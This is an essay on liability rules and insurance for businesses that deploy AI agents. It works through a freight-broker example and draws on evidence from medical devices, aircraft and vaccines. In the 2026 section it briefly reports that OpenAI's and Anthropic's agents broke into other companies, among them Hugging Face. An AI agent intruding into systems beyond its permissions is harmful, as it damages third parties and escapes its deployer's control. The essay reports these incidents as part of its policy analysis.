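
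### Pricing an agent from its records

Xu and colleagues propose a way to set prices before claims data exist. Because the same model can be harmless in one company and ruinous in another, they price an episode, which combines a customer, a task and the record of what the agent did.

Software sorts each action in the record into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message or deleting. It then scores the action from 0 to 1 for irreversibility, how much it could affect, how uncertain it was, when it happened and how clearly the log would prove that the agent caused a loss. The irreversibility score multiplies everything else, so reading a file, which scores 0, adds no risk. Sending an external message scores 0.8 and a permanent deletion scores 1.

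One of the paper's examples is a coding agent that repairs some date-handling software and then converts a live customer database. Of its ten actions, the conversion is by far the riskiest:

0.90 × (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90) = 0.62

The 0.90 is irreversibility, and the team chose the weights in the brackets for coding. The episode's score, R, is 60 percent of the average action's score plus 40 percent of the worst action's, which comes to 0.29. A standard curve, 1/(1 + e^(3 − 6R)), converts this to a 22 percent chance of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium is $12,324, which is the expected loss plus 5 percent, plus 30 percent of the average loss in the worst twentieth of cases, plus $50 for administration.

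These choices greatly affect the price. The paper's general formula averages the worst fifth of actions, which here means two actions rather than one. Using that formula would cut the estimated chance of failure from 22 to 13 percent.

To test the method, the team simulated 25,000 episodes and used 1,000 real records of coding agents. There were no insurance claims for agents, so the team based the size of losses on 31 public events, mostly cyberattacks and software failures. In the simulation, charging every customer of a product the same price gave an average error of $17,700 an episode. Pricing from the records cut the error to $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 an episode, and many would have left.

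That improvement is less impressive than it looks because the simulation generated both the agents' actions and their losses from the same hidden probability of failure, which guaranteed that the actions would help predict the losses. In a separate check on 5,000 real coding records, the score ranked a failed task above a successful one about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An expert who reviewed 300 suggested labels accepted 295 unchanged, which shows that the labels were reasonable but doesn't show that the dollar amounts were right.

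Xu and colleagues' findings on prevention are more useful. Accurate prices did not reduce the worst losses. On the 1,000 real records, those losses fell by 72 percent when a person reviewed the episodes where a review was expected to save more than it cost. These were about 19 percent of all episodes. Stopping every dangerous type of action meant reviewing 26 percent of episodes and left larger losses. Both the losses and the benefit of each review were calculated rather than observed.

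Even good prices, with the 30 percent charge for the worst cases, covered the simulated insurer's claims and costs in only 24 percent of periods. Raising the charge to 100 percent increased that share to 80 percent, but then only about half of the simulated episodes were worth insuring without extra controls, or two-thirds with them. The team limits the method to agents with a defined job and fixed permissions, and says that ordinary insurance for agents that set their own goals should wait.

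The broker's agent has a defined job, so it qualifies. An insurer using the method could charge more for releasing salmon than for looking up an order. But a message naming the wrong pallets would score about the same as one naming the right pallets, because both are the same kind of action. The insurer would still have to compare the reference numbers, or pay someone to do it, to know whether this broker was careful.

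### Do the terms reward care?

Insurers' published terms do more to limit their own losses than to encourage particular precautions. An exclusion gives the insurer no reason to care how its customer uses AI, and a limit caps what the insurer pays. Charging by volume, as aiSure does, encourages customers to use AI less, but not more carefully if every task carries the same charge. HSB and Armilla consult public lists of AI security threats when they assess risks, according to Leung and colleagues, but neither has published a discount for precautions such as having an employee check messages.

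AIUC's certification comes closest to rewarding care. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories to earn it, and that this made insurance available for the agents its customers deploy. Certification could help a broker tell a well-built agent from one that only looks the same. The difficulty of telling them apart is the main obstacle to strict deployer liability influencing developers. But certification rewards the developer's precautions more than the deployer's. ElevenLabs' test results cannot show whether a customer gives its agent needless permissions. Once a company has passed, the certificate alone gives it no reason to do better.

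As of October 2026, a newer company, Harbor, was still planning to do what the theory recommends. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor raised $10 million to monitor every agent a customer runs, block bad decisions before they take effect and cover the remaining risk with its own money. If the plan works, Harbor would gain directly from every accident it prevented.

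Ordinary security requirements may not be enough. Kenneally told Hinton that standard cyber controls did not help in 92 percent of AI incidents. She has a commercial interest in this claim, but it fits the salmon case, where stronger passwords would not have helped.

### Prices and deployments in 2026

No published figures seem to show that premiums for AI cover rose after OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other companies. Claims Journal's August article describes changes to insurers' policy wording, not prices, and says the incidents had caused no reported damage.

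There is also no well-documented case of a company abandoning an agent because it couldn't insure it. In a survey of 1,000 small and medium-sized businesses, HSB found that 74 percent already used AI before HSB began selling its own policy. Marketing was the most common use, so the survey is weak evidence about agents that move freight. Still, Kenneally says most companies have not bought AI policies, and many seem content to go without.

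Deployers might be less content with such exclusions under strict liability. At present, a careful broker usually owes nothing to an outsider harmed by its agent, so losing cover costs it little. If it owed $100,000 after every accident, it might stop using the agent when it lost cover, or carry on uninsured if it had little to lose.

Customers' insurance requirements could also affect whether companies use AI. Gallagher warns construction companies that the ISO exclusion may put them in breach of contracts or disqualify them from bidding, because project owners and public bodies often require insurance. A builder in that position might have to buy separate cover or avoid using AI on the project, even if its own lawyers thought the risk was small.

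## Does strict liability keep useful agents out of use?

Strict liability can keep useful agents out of use, mainly when their work benefits people who don't pay the deployer, or when human workers doing the same job face a more lenient rule. Heavy liability has driven useful products off the market in other industries, but the companies that withdrew them were manufacturers and their suppliers, not the businesses that used the products.

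Society can be better off when strict liability reduces the use of agents. When it made the freight broker drop its fourth monthly batch, society gained $1,000, assuming that nobody except the broker benefited from that batch.

### Benefits the broker cannot charge for

Suppose the agent is good at filling trucks that would otherwise drive home empty, and that people along the route gain $2,000 a batch from quieter roads and cleaner air. The fourth batch is then worth $6,000, of which the broker receives only $4,000. It still costs $5,000 in checks and expected harm, so it is worth running. Under strict liability the broker bears the whole $5,000 and drops the batch, but under negligence it pays only the $3,000 for checks and runs it.

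The last column of the table adds the slower reading of messages, a precaution that courts cannot observe. It costs $500 a batch and halves the remaining risk.

| Rule | Batches run | Value to the broker | Benefit to outsiders | Checks and expected harm | Net gain | Net gain if slower reading is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 4 | $30,000 | $8,000 | $20,000 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
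| Strict liability | 3 | $26,000 | $6,000 | $15,000 | $17,000 | $18,500 |
| Strict liability and a $2,000 subsidy per batch | 4 | $30,000 | $8,000 | $20,000 | $18,000 | $20,000 |

Negligence does better by $1,000 a month if there are no hidden precautions. If slower reading is possible, strict liability does better by $500, even without a subsidy, because the extra care on three batches is worth more than the missing fourth batch.

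In the notation of Shavell's model, if each unit of activity brings outsiders a benefit b, the best activity level is where

u′(z) + b = k + p(k)h

Under negligence, an injurer who takes due care expands the activity until u′(z) = k. This level is right only if the outside benefit b equals p(k)h, the expected harm that remains after due care. Negligence therefore works like a subsidy of p(k)h per unit, paid by the victims. In the example, the subsidy and the outside benefit both happen to be $2,000.

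The subsidy and the benefit to outsiders will usually differ, because the subsidy depends on how dangerous the agent is, not on how much good it does. In the version of the example where the $3,000 checks leave a 6 percent chance of an accident, negligence gives the broker a hidden subsidy of $6,000 a batch, although outsiders still gain only $2,000. The best number of batches is two, but the broker runs four under negligence, for a net gain of $2,000, and one under strict liability, for a net gain of $5,000.

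### Ramakrishnan's case against strict liability

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability for AI is that it forces companies to bear all the costs of an activity even when they don't receive all its benefits. He expects this mismatch to be especially large for general-purpose technologies, and he considers the models behind AI agents at least as general-purpose as computers or the internet.

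An old reply is that a business should close if its profits cannot cover the damage it does. An English judge made this argument in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), after sparks from a traction engine set fire to a haystack. Ramakrishnan answers that this overstates how well markets work. He adds that liability affects many smaller decisions, not just whether to stay in business. For example, a developer must decide how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If it has to pay whenever somebody uses an answer for self-harm, it will make the model refuse too often. If it pays only when answering was unjustified, and courts judge that correctly, its interests match society's. Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models already warn against "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability."

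Deployers make similar decisions. The broker could set its agent to wait for a dispatcher whenever two reference numbers look alike. A strictly liable broker would weigh the delay against the full cost of a spoiled load, but it would ignore the benefit to outsiders of the truck leaving on time, so it might make the agent wait too often.

Most of Ramakrishnan's examples concern developers, though, and many involve misuse by other people. In one, a model teaches a beginner to program so well that he can break into a crypto wallet. Ramakrishnan thinks it highly implausible that the developer should pay just because it released the model. One of his reasons is that the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee everything people will do with it, which also makes the risk hard to insure. This reason applies less to deployers. The broker, for example, knows that its agent moves freight.

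### Subsidies, prices and private benefits

Shavell and Weil both accept that external benefits matter but think subsidies are the right response. Weil suggests grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of AI development that help outsiders. As the table shows, a strictly liable broker with a $2,000 subsidy runs the right number of batches and still has a reason to read messages slowly.

Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could run such a scheme, since nobody can list in advance every benefit that general-purpose models might bring. He also points out that a general subsidy would not change decisions about particular uses. If the broker were paid $2,000 for every batch, it could collect the money for moving bricks and still not use the agent for salmon, even if refrigerated trucks drove home empty more often than any others. A subsidy would have to reward the specific uses that help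 outsiders, and he thinks legislators are unlikely to enact one soon.

This is a good argument for judges, who can't create subsidies or change taxes. It is weaker for legislators, who could pass strict liability and a subsidy in the same law. Even a crude subsidy might work better than negligence, under which the hidden subsidy is larger for more dangerous agents.

Businesses can sometimes charge for benefits that look external. If half of the $2,000 went to cold stores whose loading docks became less crowded, the broker could ask them for $1,000 a batch, but it couldn't bill everyone who lives near the road. The fourth batch would then bring in $5,000, just enough to cover its cost under strict liability.

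The argument from external benefits is weak when most of the benefit is private. A company whose agent writes its invoices faster receives nearly all of the gain, and its customers can pay for any improvement they notice. An agent's work can also be worth less to society than to its user. If an agent books the last place in a fitness class, someone else can't have it. In cases like these, a negligence rule still gives the deployer a hidden subsidy, with little or no outside benefit to justify it.

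### Dispatchers and agents under different rules

Strict liability for agents alone could also make companies keep human workers who cause more harm than agents would. Suppose the broker can give a batch either to its dispatchers or to its agent. If everyone takes due care, the dispatchers cause $4,000 of expected harm and the agent causes $2,000. Using the agent also saves the broker $1,500, so the agent is the better choice by $3,500 a batch.

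The next table shows what the broker pays for each option on top of the agent's running costs.

| Rule | Dispatchers | Agent | Broker's choice | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence for both | $1,500 | $0 | Agent | $2,000 |
| Strict liability for the agent only | $1,500 | $2,000 | Dispatchers | $4,000 |
| Strict liability for both | $5,500 | $2,000 | Agent | $2,000 |

If only the agent is subject to strict liability, the broker saves $500 by keeping its dispatchers instead of using the agent, but expected harm is twice as high. A study that counted only accidents caused by agents would show this as an improvement.

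If dispatchers and agents face the same rule, the broker chooses the agent. But negligence for both leads to the right choice here only because the agent is both cheaper and safer. If the agent caused $6,000 of expected harm instead of $2,000, the broker would still use it under negligence to save $1,500, even though it would cause $2,000 more harm than the dispatchers. Under strict liability for both, the broker would keep the dispatchers, because they would cost $5,500 and the agent would cost $6,000.

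Strict liability for both agents and dispatchers would make employers pay for every dispatcher's blameless mistakes, which goes far beyond current law. But employers already have to pay for their staff's careless mistakes. The example assumes that all of the dispatchers' mistakes are blameless, and a court might well call misreading a reference number careless. If carelessness accounts for more than $500 of the dispatchers' $4,000 in expected harm, they cost the broker more than an agent does under strict liability, so the broker switches to the agent.

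Current law can instead bias the choice toward agents. If carelessness accounts for half of the harm dispatchers are expected to cause, they cost the broker $3,500 a batch more than a carefully supervised agent for which the broker owes nothing. The broker would then prefer the agent even if the agent caused $8,000 of expected harm. Strict liability for agents would correct that bias, but it might create a bias toward people in jobs where they make many mistakes that courts excuse.

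Another way to avoid favouring human workers would be to make deployers pay only when an agent does worse than a competent person. But that comparison may not last, as Ramakrishnan explains in discussing whether a model itself can be negligent. If nearly all doctors come to use the same diagnostic model, comparing its error rate with theirs means comparing the model with itself. Some agents also have no human counterpart, such as an assistant that runs a whole house and accidentally burns it down.

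A human benchmark could also discourage developers from improving their systems beyond human performance, and Herbosch thinks the law should encourage such improvement. He also notes that an agent that performs worse than people may still be worth using if it saves enough money. Strict liability for agents that perform better or worse than people gives a company reason to weigh the savings against the harm, without a court having to determine a benchmark.

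### Costs beyond the expected harm

A strictly liable broker may also drop its third batch, which is worth $6,000 to the broker and costs $5,000. The batch also brings outsiders a $2,000 benefit, so losing it costs society $3,000. The broker would drop the batch if anything added more than $1,000 a batch to its costs.

Strict liability can keep a useful agent out of use if the deployer is risk-averse. A 2 percent chance of losing $100,000 costs $2,000 on average, but the owner of a small company may dread it much more than a certain bill for $2,000. If she would pay more than $3,000 to avoid the risk, she will drop the batch. Insurance at a fair price would solve the problem, but the broker may not be able to get it.

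Legal costs and excessive damages have a similar effect. The third batch becomes unprofitable if the broker spends more than $50,000 on lawyers for each accident, or if awards for a $100,000 loss average more than $150,000. A careful broker would face fewer claims under negligence, because exporters would sue less often if they expected to lose.

These costs are harder for small firms to bear. In a year of 36 batches, the broker has a 36 percent chance of exactly one accident and a 16 percent chance of two or more. With $150,000 in the bank, it could survive one accident but not two. A company that runs 3,600 batches a year expects 72 accidents and will usually have between 55 and 89, so it can treat them as an ordinary expense. Its fixed costs per batch are also lower. If the legal advice and record-keeping needed to prepare for claims cost $18,000 a year, that is $500 a batch for the broker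 and $5 for the larger company.

Strict liability may hardly affect the smallest firms, because they can't pay for an accident anyway. It is hardest on firms that have money to lose but can't absorb a bad year. If those firms stop using agents, their work may go to careful large companies or to careless tiny ones.

### What kinds of liability have other industries faced?

Viscusi's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* lists medicines, medical devices, private aircraft, cars and cigarettes among the products best known for liability claims. Much of the evidence on whether liability keeps useful products off the market comes from a few of these industries. It mostly concerns companies whose role is like that of an AI agent's developer, not its deployer.

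| Case | Who faced the claims | Type of liability | Closest counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large manufacturers in the 1980s | Manufacturers | Product liability, partly strict | Developer |
| Malpractice reforms | Doctors | Negligence | Deployer |
| Medical device lawsuits, 1995–2020 | Device makers | Product liability, partly strict | Developer |
| Jaw implants | A supplier of raw materials | Product liability, though the supplier won at trial | Company that supplies the underlying model |
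| Small aircraft | Aircraft makers | Strict product liability | Developer |
| Childhood vaccines | Vaccine makers | Product liability, partly strict | Developer |

None of these cases involves strict liability for the business that uses a product. Only the malpractice reforms changed the liability of users, and doctors generally pay damages only if they were careless.

### Research spending and medical devices

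Liability can encourage innovation as well as discourage it, because a company that pays for accidents has reason to develop safer products. Viscusi and Moore tested this in a 1993 study, discussed in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019). Among large American companies in the 1980s, they found that those with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research relative to their size. At the sample's average liability costs, the effect was to raise this ratio by 15 percent, but at very high levels of liability the effect was negative.

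This study compared companies at roughly one point in time, so it can't fully separate cause from effect. Companies that do a lot of research may sell newer and riskier products, which would make their insurance more expensive. Rose-Ackerman (1994), in *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, judged the evidence on tort law and innovation inconclusive. She also warned against relying on anecdotes about lawsuits, noting that only about one in ten medical malpractice injuries led to a lawsuit.

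In research published in 2017, Galasso and Luo compared American states that reduced doctors' malpractice liability with states that did not. Patenting of medical devices fell significantly where liability fell. They think lower liability weakened doctors' demand for technology that prevents injuries, and that this outweighed any greater willingness to use risky devices. The finding is encouraging for deployer liability, because a doctor choosing a device for a patient is much like a broker choosing an agent that could harm an exporter. But the doctors were liable for negligence rather than strictly liable, and the study measured patenting, not how much doctors used the devices.

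A later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), looked at lawsuits against device makers themselves. It followed 45 leading firms from 1995 to 2020 and recorded when they applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell new devices. While a firm was defending a major group of lawsuits over one type of device, it was about 40 percent less likely to apply to sell another of that type. Other firms making the same type of device were also less likely to apply, though the drop was smaller. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average.

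The decline did not spread to other types of device, even closely related ones, and applications recovered soon after the litigation ended. The firms did not patent less, and the devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits were less likely than earlier ones to be linked to deaths and injuries. Firms may face lawsuits because their technology is already in trouble, so Galasso and Luo also studied changes in litigation that had other causes. One was a 2008 Supreme Court decision that barred many state-law claims over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. The results were similar, which supports the conclusion that lawsuits made new devices scarcer for several years but also safer.

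### The supplier that won its cases and left anyway

Liability had its worst effects in medical devices when it reached a company that earned almost nothing from the risky product. Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants in the 1980s. Its implants began to break up inside patients, and it filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, a large chemical company that had supplied the polymer. Galasso and Luo report 651 lawsuits against it. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but that took ten years and more than $40 million. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of its material, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars in total from the implants.

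DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In a survey for the device industry's trade association, about 60 percent of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

Galasso and Luo use a simple model to show how a supplier might reach this decision. The most that each customer in the risky market would pay for a unit is spread evenly between zero and $1. A supplier without liability charges 50 cents and sells to half of them. If each sale also brings an expected liability cost of l dollars, the supplier's best price is (1 + l)/2. With l at 50 cents, the price rises to 75 cents and only a quarter of customers buy. Once l exceeds $1, no price is profitable. A supplier that earns most of its money elsewhere loses very little by leaving the market.

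To measure the effect on innovation, Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, which had been at the centre of the lawsuits. Patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36 percent relative to other devices after 1990. The decline was greater among American companies than among foreign ones, which had better access to foreign suppliers. That suggests the loss of materials mattered, and not just patients' fear of implants. Suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not measurably change. The published version of the study, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo 2022), keeps the two main findings, on implants and on polymers.

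Congress passed a law in 1998 to protect suppliers of implant materials, and implant patenting recovered gradually four or five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the value of any injuries avoided.

AI developers could end up in DuPont's position. A developer that charges the broker $400 a month would need almost 21 years of fees to cover one $100,000 claim. If such claims became common, it might stop serving freight companies but keep its other customers. Strict deployer liability would help protect the developer if deployers paid the claims and nobody went on to sue the developer. But Vitek's patients sued DuPont after Vitek went bankrupt, and people harmed by a bankrupt deployer's agents would have the same reason to sue a richer defendant.

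### Small aircraft before and after 1994

American makers of small aircraft faced claims over planes they had built decades earlier. Annual sales fell from about 18,000 planes in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Cessna and Beech, two of the three main manufacturers, stopped making small planes, and the third, Piper, went bankrupt.

*Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) attributes a 90 percent fall in sales of new planes to liability costs, which rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986. The early 1980s also brought a deep recession and very high interest rates, so liability may not be the only cause. Because fewer people bought new planes, the average plane in use got older. Nelson and Drews estimate that this raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy home-built planes, which crash more often. Strict liability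 for manufacturers seems to have made new planes scarcer and flying more dangerous.

In aviation, liability raised the price of new planes without making it more expensive to keep old ones. The equivalent for AI would be a company that keeps an old, error-prone agent because liability has made a new one too expensive. Strict deployer liability should not cause this as long as it covers both agents, because the company would also pay for the old agent's accidents and so have a reason to upgrade. A rule that covered AI agents but not older software could give companies a reason to keep the older software.

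In 1994, Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended most claims against the makers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) reports that lawsuits fell from a high of 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001. Cessna and Beech resumed production soon after the law passed, and a reorganised Piper returned in 1995. The law helped sales of new planes because manufacturers knew their liability for each one would eventually end. AI developers have less to gain from such a time limit, since customers often replace their software within months.

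Helland and Tabarrok used the age limit to study the people who flew the planes. Manufacturers build the same model for several years, so some planes of one model were over 18 years old while others were not. The manufacturer could no longer change the design of either group. Once the researchers allowed for gradual effects of age, the main difference between the groups was whether the owner, the pilot or their families could sue the manufacturer after a crash. Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) summarises the published finding that the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6 percent when the manufacturer's liability ended.

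Owners and pilots had more to lose once they couldn't recover damages. They wore seat belts more often, filed more flight plans, and flew less, especially at night, according to Helland and Tabarrok. The 13.6 percent fall in accidents therefore reflects both safer flying and less flying, and it doesn't show how much came from each.

The study supports putting liability on whoever controls the risk day to day, which for an AI agent is often the deployer. But most of the pressure on pilots came from the danger to themselves, whereas an exporter's spoiled salmon does not hurt the broker unless the law makes the broker pay.

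### Vaccine shortages and the 1986 law

Vaccines are a stronger example of external benefits, because a vaccinated child is less likely to infect other people. In the 1980s, American parents sued the makers of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, alleging that it had caused brain damage and other injuries. The Supreme Court later described the result in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Families filed only nine such lawsuits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and there were shortages when the last one, Lederle, had production problems in 1984. Lederle estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

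Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which restricted lawsuits against manufacturers and created a fund, paid for by a tax on vaccines, that compensates injured people without proof of fault. Ramakrishnan cites research by Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, who credits this protection with reviving the vaccine market and encouraging research. Galasso and Luo note that the economist Amy Finkelstein linked three policies that supported vaccine use, including the 1986 law, to a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines. That figure does not isolate the effect of the liability protection, because the other two policies worked by increasing demand.

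The lawsuits combined negligence with strict product liability, so a pure negligence rule would not necessarily have kept the manufacturers in the market. The shortage also depended on how few manufacturers there were. If one freight broker gives up its agent, hundreds of others can take its customers, but one of the few companies that train the best models would be much harder to replace if it stopped serving freight brokers. The vaccine case is therefore a stronger warning against unlimited liability for developers than against strict liability for deployers.

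### Would liability stop companies from using agents?

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that strict liability would impede the use of agents if deployers had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. It proposes a public register linking each agent to a legally responsible person, and software that checks the agent's actions against legal rules as it works. Better tools for control and insurance would make strict liability easier to bear. But the paper does not test its prediction about agent use, and it lists empirical testing among its open questions.

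A study of whether strict liability keeps useful agents out of use should ask companies which tasks they would take away from their agents if they had to pay for every accident, and who would do those tasks instead. It should also find out who benefits from each task, because a hospital that stops using an agent to catch missed diagnoses gives up something different from a broker that stops asking for hourly freight quotes. Asking companies only whether they worry about liability would not settle the question, because they already worry about lawsuits under negligence, and a manager may name liability as a barrier when the agent isn't good enough.

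Companies may also know too little about their own use of agents to answer such a survey accurately. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations have agents in use that nobody approved, often without their directors' knowledge. If a dispatcher is running the fourth batch on a private account without the broker's knowledge, the broker can't decide whether that batch is worth the risk.

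## Does strict liability make firms learn about risks or avoid learning?

Strict liability gives firms a reason to learn how to prevent accidents, but it can also discourage them from keeping records that victims could use against them. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether victims can prove who caused their loss without the firm's help.

### Why a strictly liable broker would test more

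Suppose the freight broker suspects that its agent confuses certain consignments. The broker can test the agent on a year of old orders for $3,000. The test has a one-in-three chance of revealing a useful precaution, such as having the agent ask the cold store to describe the goods before releasing them. The precaution would cost $500 a batch and cut the chance of a $100,000 accident from 2 percent to 1 percent.

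Under strict liability, the precaution would save the broker $1,000 a batch in expected damages, for a net gain of $500 a batch, or $18,000 a year over 36 batches. A one-in-three chance of that gain is worth $6,000, so the broker runs the test. No court has to know that the precaution exists, and the exporter doesn't have to hire an expert to explain what a careful broker would have done.

Under negligence, the broker already owes nothing if it does the usual checks, so the discovery wouldn't save it any money. If a court decided that a careful broker who knew about the precaution would use it, the broker would have to spend another $500 on each of the 48 batches it runs a year under negligence, leaving it $24,000 a year worse off than if it hadn't known.

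According to Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), Shavell reached a similar result in 1992. If courts judge a firm only by what it actually knew, the firm may refuse information even when it is cheap. Strict liability leads the firm to gather the right amount. Courts could instead ask what the firm should have known, but would then have to decide which tests were worth running.

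### Toxic chemicals and the value of ignorance

Wagner objects that Shavell's result assumes victims can get their evidence from somewhere other than the firm. Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical must produce research showing that the chemical can cause it, and the manufacturer is usually best placed to do that research. If it does none, it can generally avoid liability. If it tests the chemical and finds a danger, it may give victims the evidence they need. Wagner calls these effects "immunity for ignorance" and "penalty for knowledge".

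At the time, there was no toxicity research on more than 80 percent of the chemicals in commerce. The US National Research Council found that chemicals likely to be dangerous were not tested more than others. Wagner also examined 43 chemicals and found that each typically had between ten and a thousand times as many mentions in patents as toxicity studies. Of 195 studies on people, 95 percent came from universities and research institutions, which suggests that manufacturers did little of this research, or at least published little of it.

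These figures fit her theory, but we can't tell from them how much of the ignorance was due to liability. Testing is expensive, customers rarely reward it, and Wagner also blames weak regulation. The figures also don't separate the effect of strict liability from that of negligence, since victims must prove causation under both. Wagner (2024), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, argues that many companies have also postponed or reduced their liability by manipulating the scientific record on their products.

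Harm from AI agents can appear immediately, as with spoiled salmon, while harm from toxic chemicals often appears later. Wagner expects less trouble with causation when harm is immediate, but the exporter may still struggle to find out whose mistake it was.

### Would strict liability make records more dangerous to keep?

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability gives developers a stronger motive to avoid creating evidence that they caused harm. Attacks are harder to trace to a downloadable model, so a developer may prefer to publish a model's weights even though doing so is riskier. Under negligence, the developer also has to worry that a court will find publication careless, a deterrent that Ramakrishnan thinks is missing under strict liability.

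That goes too far, because a strictly liable developer also pays more if the riskier option causes more provable harm. If publishing the weights triples the harm from attacks and halves the victims' chance of proving their case, the developer's expected damages rise by half, so it has a reason to keep the model on its servers. Ramakrishnan is right only when publication reduces the chance of proof by a larger factor than it increases the harm. Deployers face a similar choice between an agent whose supplier keeps records and a downloaded model that records nothing.

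The same fear could lead companies to tell the public less. A company that owed money for every accident it described might publish less than OpenAI did about the break-in at Hugging Face. But current law already discourages candour, and Ramakrishnan notes that strict liability would solve only part of this problem. Evidence that a company knew about a danger can still bring punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct.

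### A recording that helps both sides

Suppose the broker's agent phones the cold store instead of writing to it. When pallets go to the wrong truck, nobody can tell whether the agent gave the wrong number or a worker misheard it. The exporter can prove the agent's mistakes only half the time.

The broker can spend $100 a batch to record the calls and have an employee listen for near misses. This cuts the agent's chance of causing an accident from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, which prevents $500 of expected harm. But if the broker keeps the recordings, the exporter can prove the agent's mistakes 90 percent of the time.

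A strictly liable broker expects to pay $1,000 a batch in damages if it keeps no recordings, and $1,350 if it does, plus $100 to record and listen. It therefore keeps no recordings, even though they would leave society $400 a batch better off.

More generally, let c be the cost of a log and h the harm from an accident. The log changes the probability of an accident from p₀ to p₁ and the victim's chance of proving causation from q₀ to q₁. The firm keeps the log if

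c + p₁q₁h < p₀q₀h

Society is better off with the log if c + p₁h < p₀h. The two conditions agree when victims can always prove causation. In the example, the broker would keep its recordings only if the exporter could win more than 72.5 percent of its cases without them.

Recordings can also protect the broker. Suppose the cold store's workers misdirect a load in 1 percent of batches and, without recordings, courts wrongly blame the broker for half of those losses. That adds $500 a batch to the cost of having no recordings, which makes keeping them slightly cheaper than not keeping them.

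But the broker would be more tempted to listen to the recordings every evening and then delete them. It would learn how to prevent accidents without leaving evidence of the ones that still happened.

| What the broker does | Expected harm from the agent | Broker's cost if only the agent makes mistakes | Broker's cost if courts also blame it for half of the workers' mistakes | Broker's cost if courts presume that a broker without recordings caused the loss |
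|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no recordings | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,500 | $3,000 |
| Listens and keeps the recordings | $1,500 | $1,450 | $1,450 | $1,450 |
| Listens, then deletes them | $1,500 | $850 | $1,350 | $2,600 |

Deleting is the cheapest choice unless courts presume against the broker. The example therefore suggests that strict liability may discourage firms from keeping records more than it discourages them from learning. Courts can punish a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but that rule may not cover a broker that routinely deletes everything the same day.

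### The same recordings under negligence

Recordings can't hurt a careful broker under negligence, because it owes nothing even if they prove that its agent made the mistake. They don't save it money either, so it won't spend the $100 unless courts treat recording as part of due care. If courts do, the broker can avoid liability by spending $100 a batch on recordings. Negligence then gives it a much better reason to keep them than strict liability does, which supports Ramakrishnan.

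Weil has identified a difficulty with this. In a negligence case, the exporter must prove that the broker's carelessness caused the loss, not just that its agent did. Recordings would have prevented only one in four of the agent's accidents, so any particular accident would probably have happened even with them. If the court requires ordinary proof, the exporter loses the case even though the broker was careless, and the broker still has no reason to record anything.

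Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi held that if conduct was negligent because it raised the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened, a court could find that the negligence had caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a captain made no attempt to rescue a sailor who had fallen overboard and whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. The court awarded full damages, although a search might well have failed.

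Judges are more willing to help victims in this way when the evidence of carelessness is strong. Ramakrishnan speculates that under strict liability, where victims need not present such evidence, judges might dismiss more cases for lack of proof of causation. If so, the exporter would no longer have to prove carelessness but would find it harder to prove causation. Even then, it would not have to show that a recording would have saved its fish.

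### Making firms keep their logs

A government could require deployers to keep logs. When only the agent makes mistakes, the broker would save $600 a batch by deleting its recordings. If inspectors checked one batch in 20, the fine would have to exceed $12,000 to make deletion unprofitable.

Compulsory logs work better with strict liability than with negligence if courts don't require anyone to study them. Suppose $20 of the $100 goes to storing the recordings and $80 to listening to them. A strictly liable broker that has to store them will also listen, because listening saves it $450 a batch in expected damages. A broker that owes nothing under negligence will store the recordings and ignore them.

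Yao proposes requiring deployers or developers to keep tamper-evident records of instructions, approvals, permissions and the agent's use of tools, a remedy that doesn't depend on inspectors. If the records are missing or selective, a court could infer that the full records would have hurt the case of whoever controlled the logging, or make that party disprove the victim's claim. Both measures concern what caused the loss, whereas a presumption based on an agent's malfunction concerns whether someone was careless.

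The last column of the table shows how a presumption about causation would change the broker's choice. A broker without recordings would pay for all of its agent's mistakes and the cold store's, so keeping the recordings would be $1,150 a batch cheaper than deleting them. A weaker presumption could also work. When only the agent makes mistakes, the broker keeps recordings if deleting them would leave the exporter with a better than 90 percent chance of winning.

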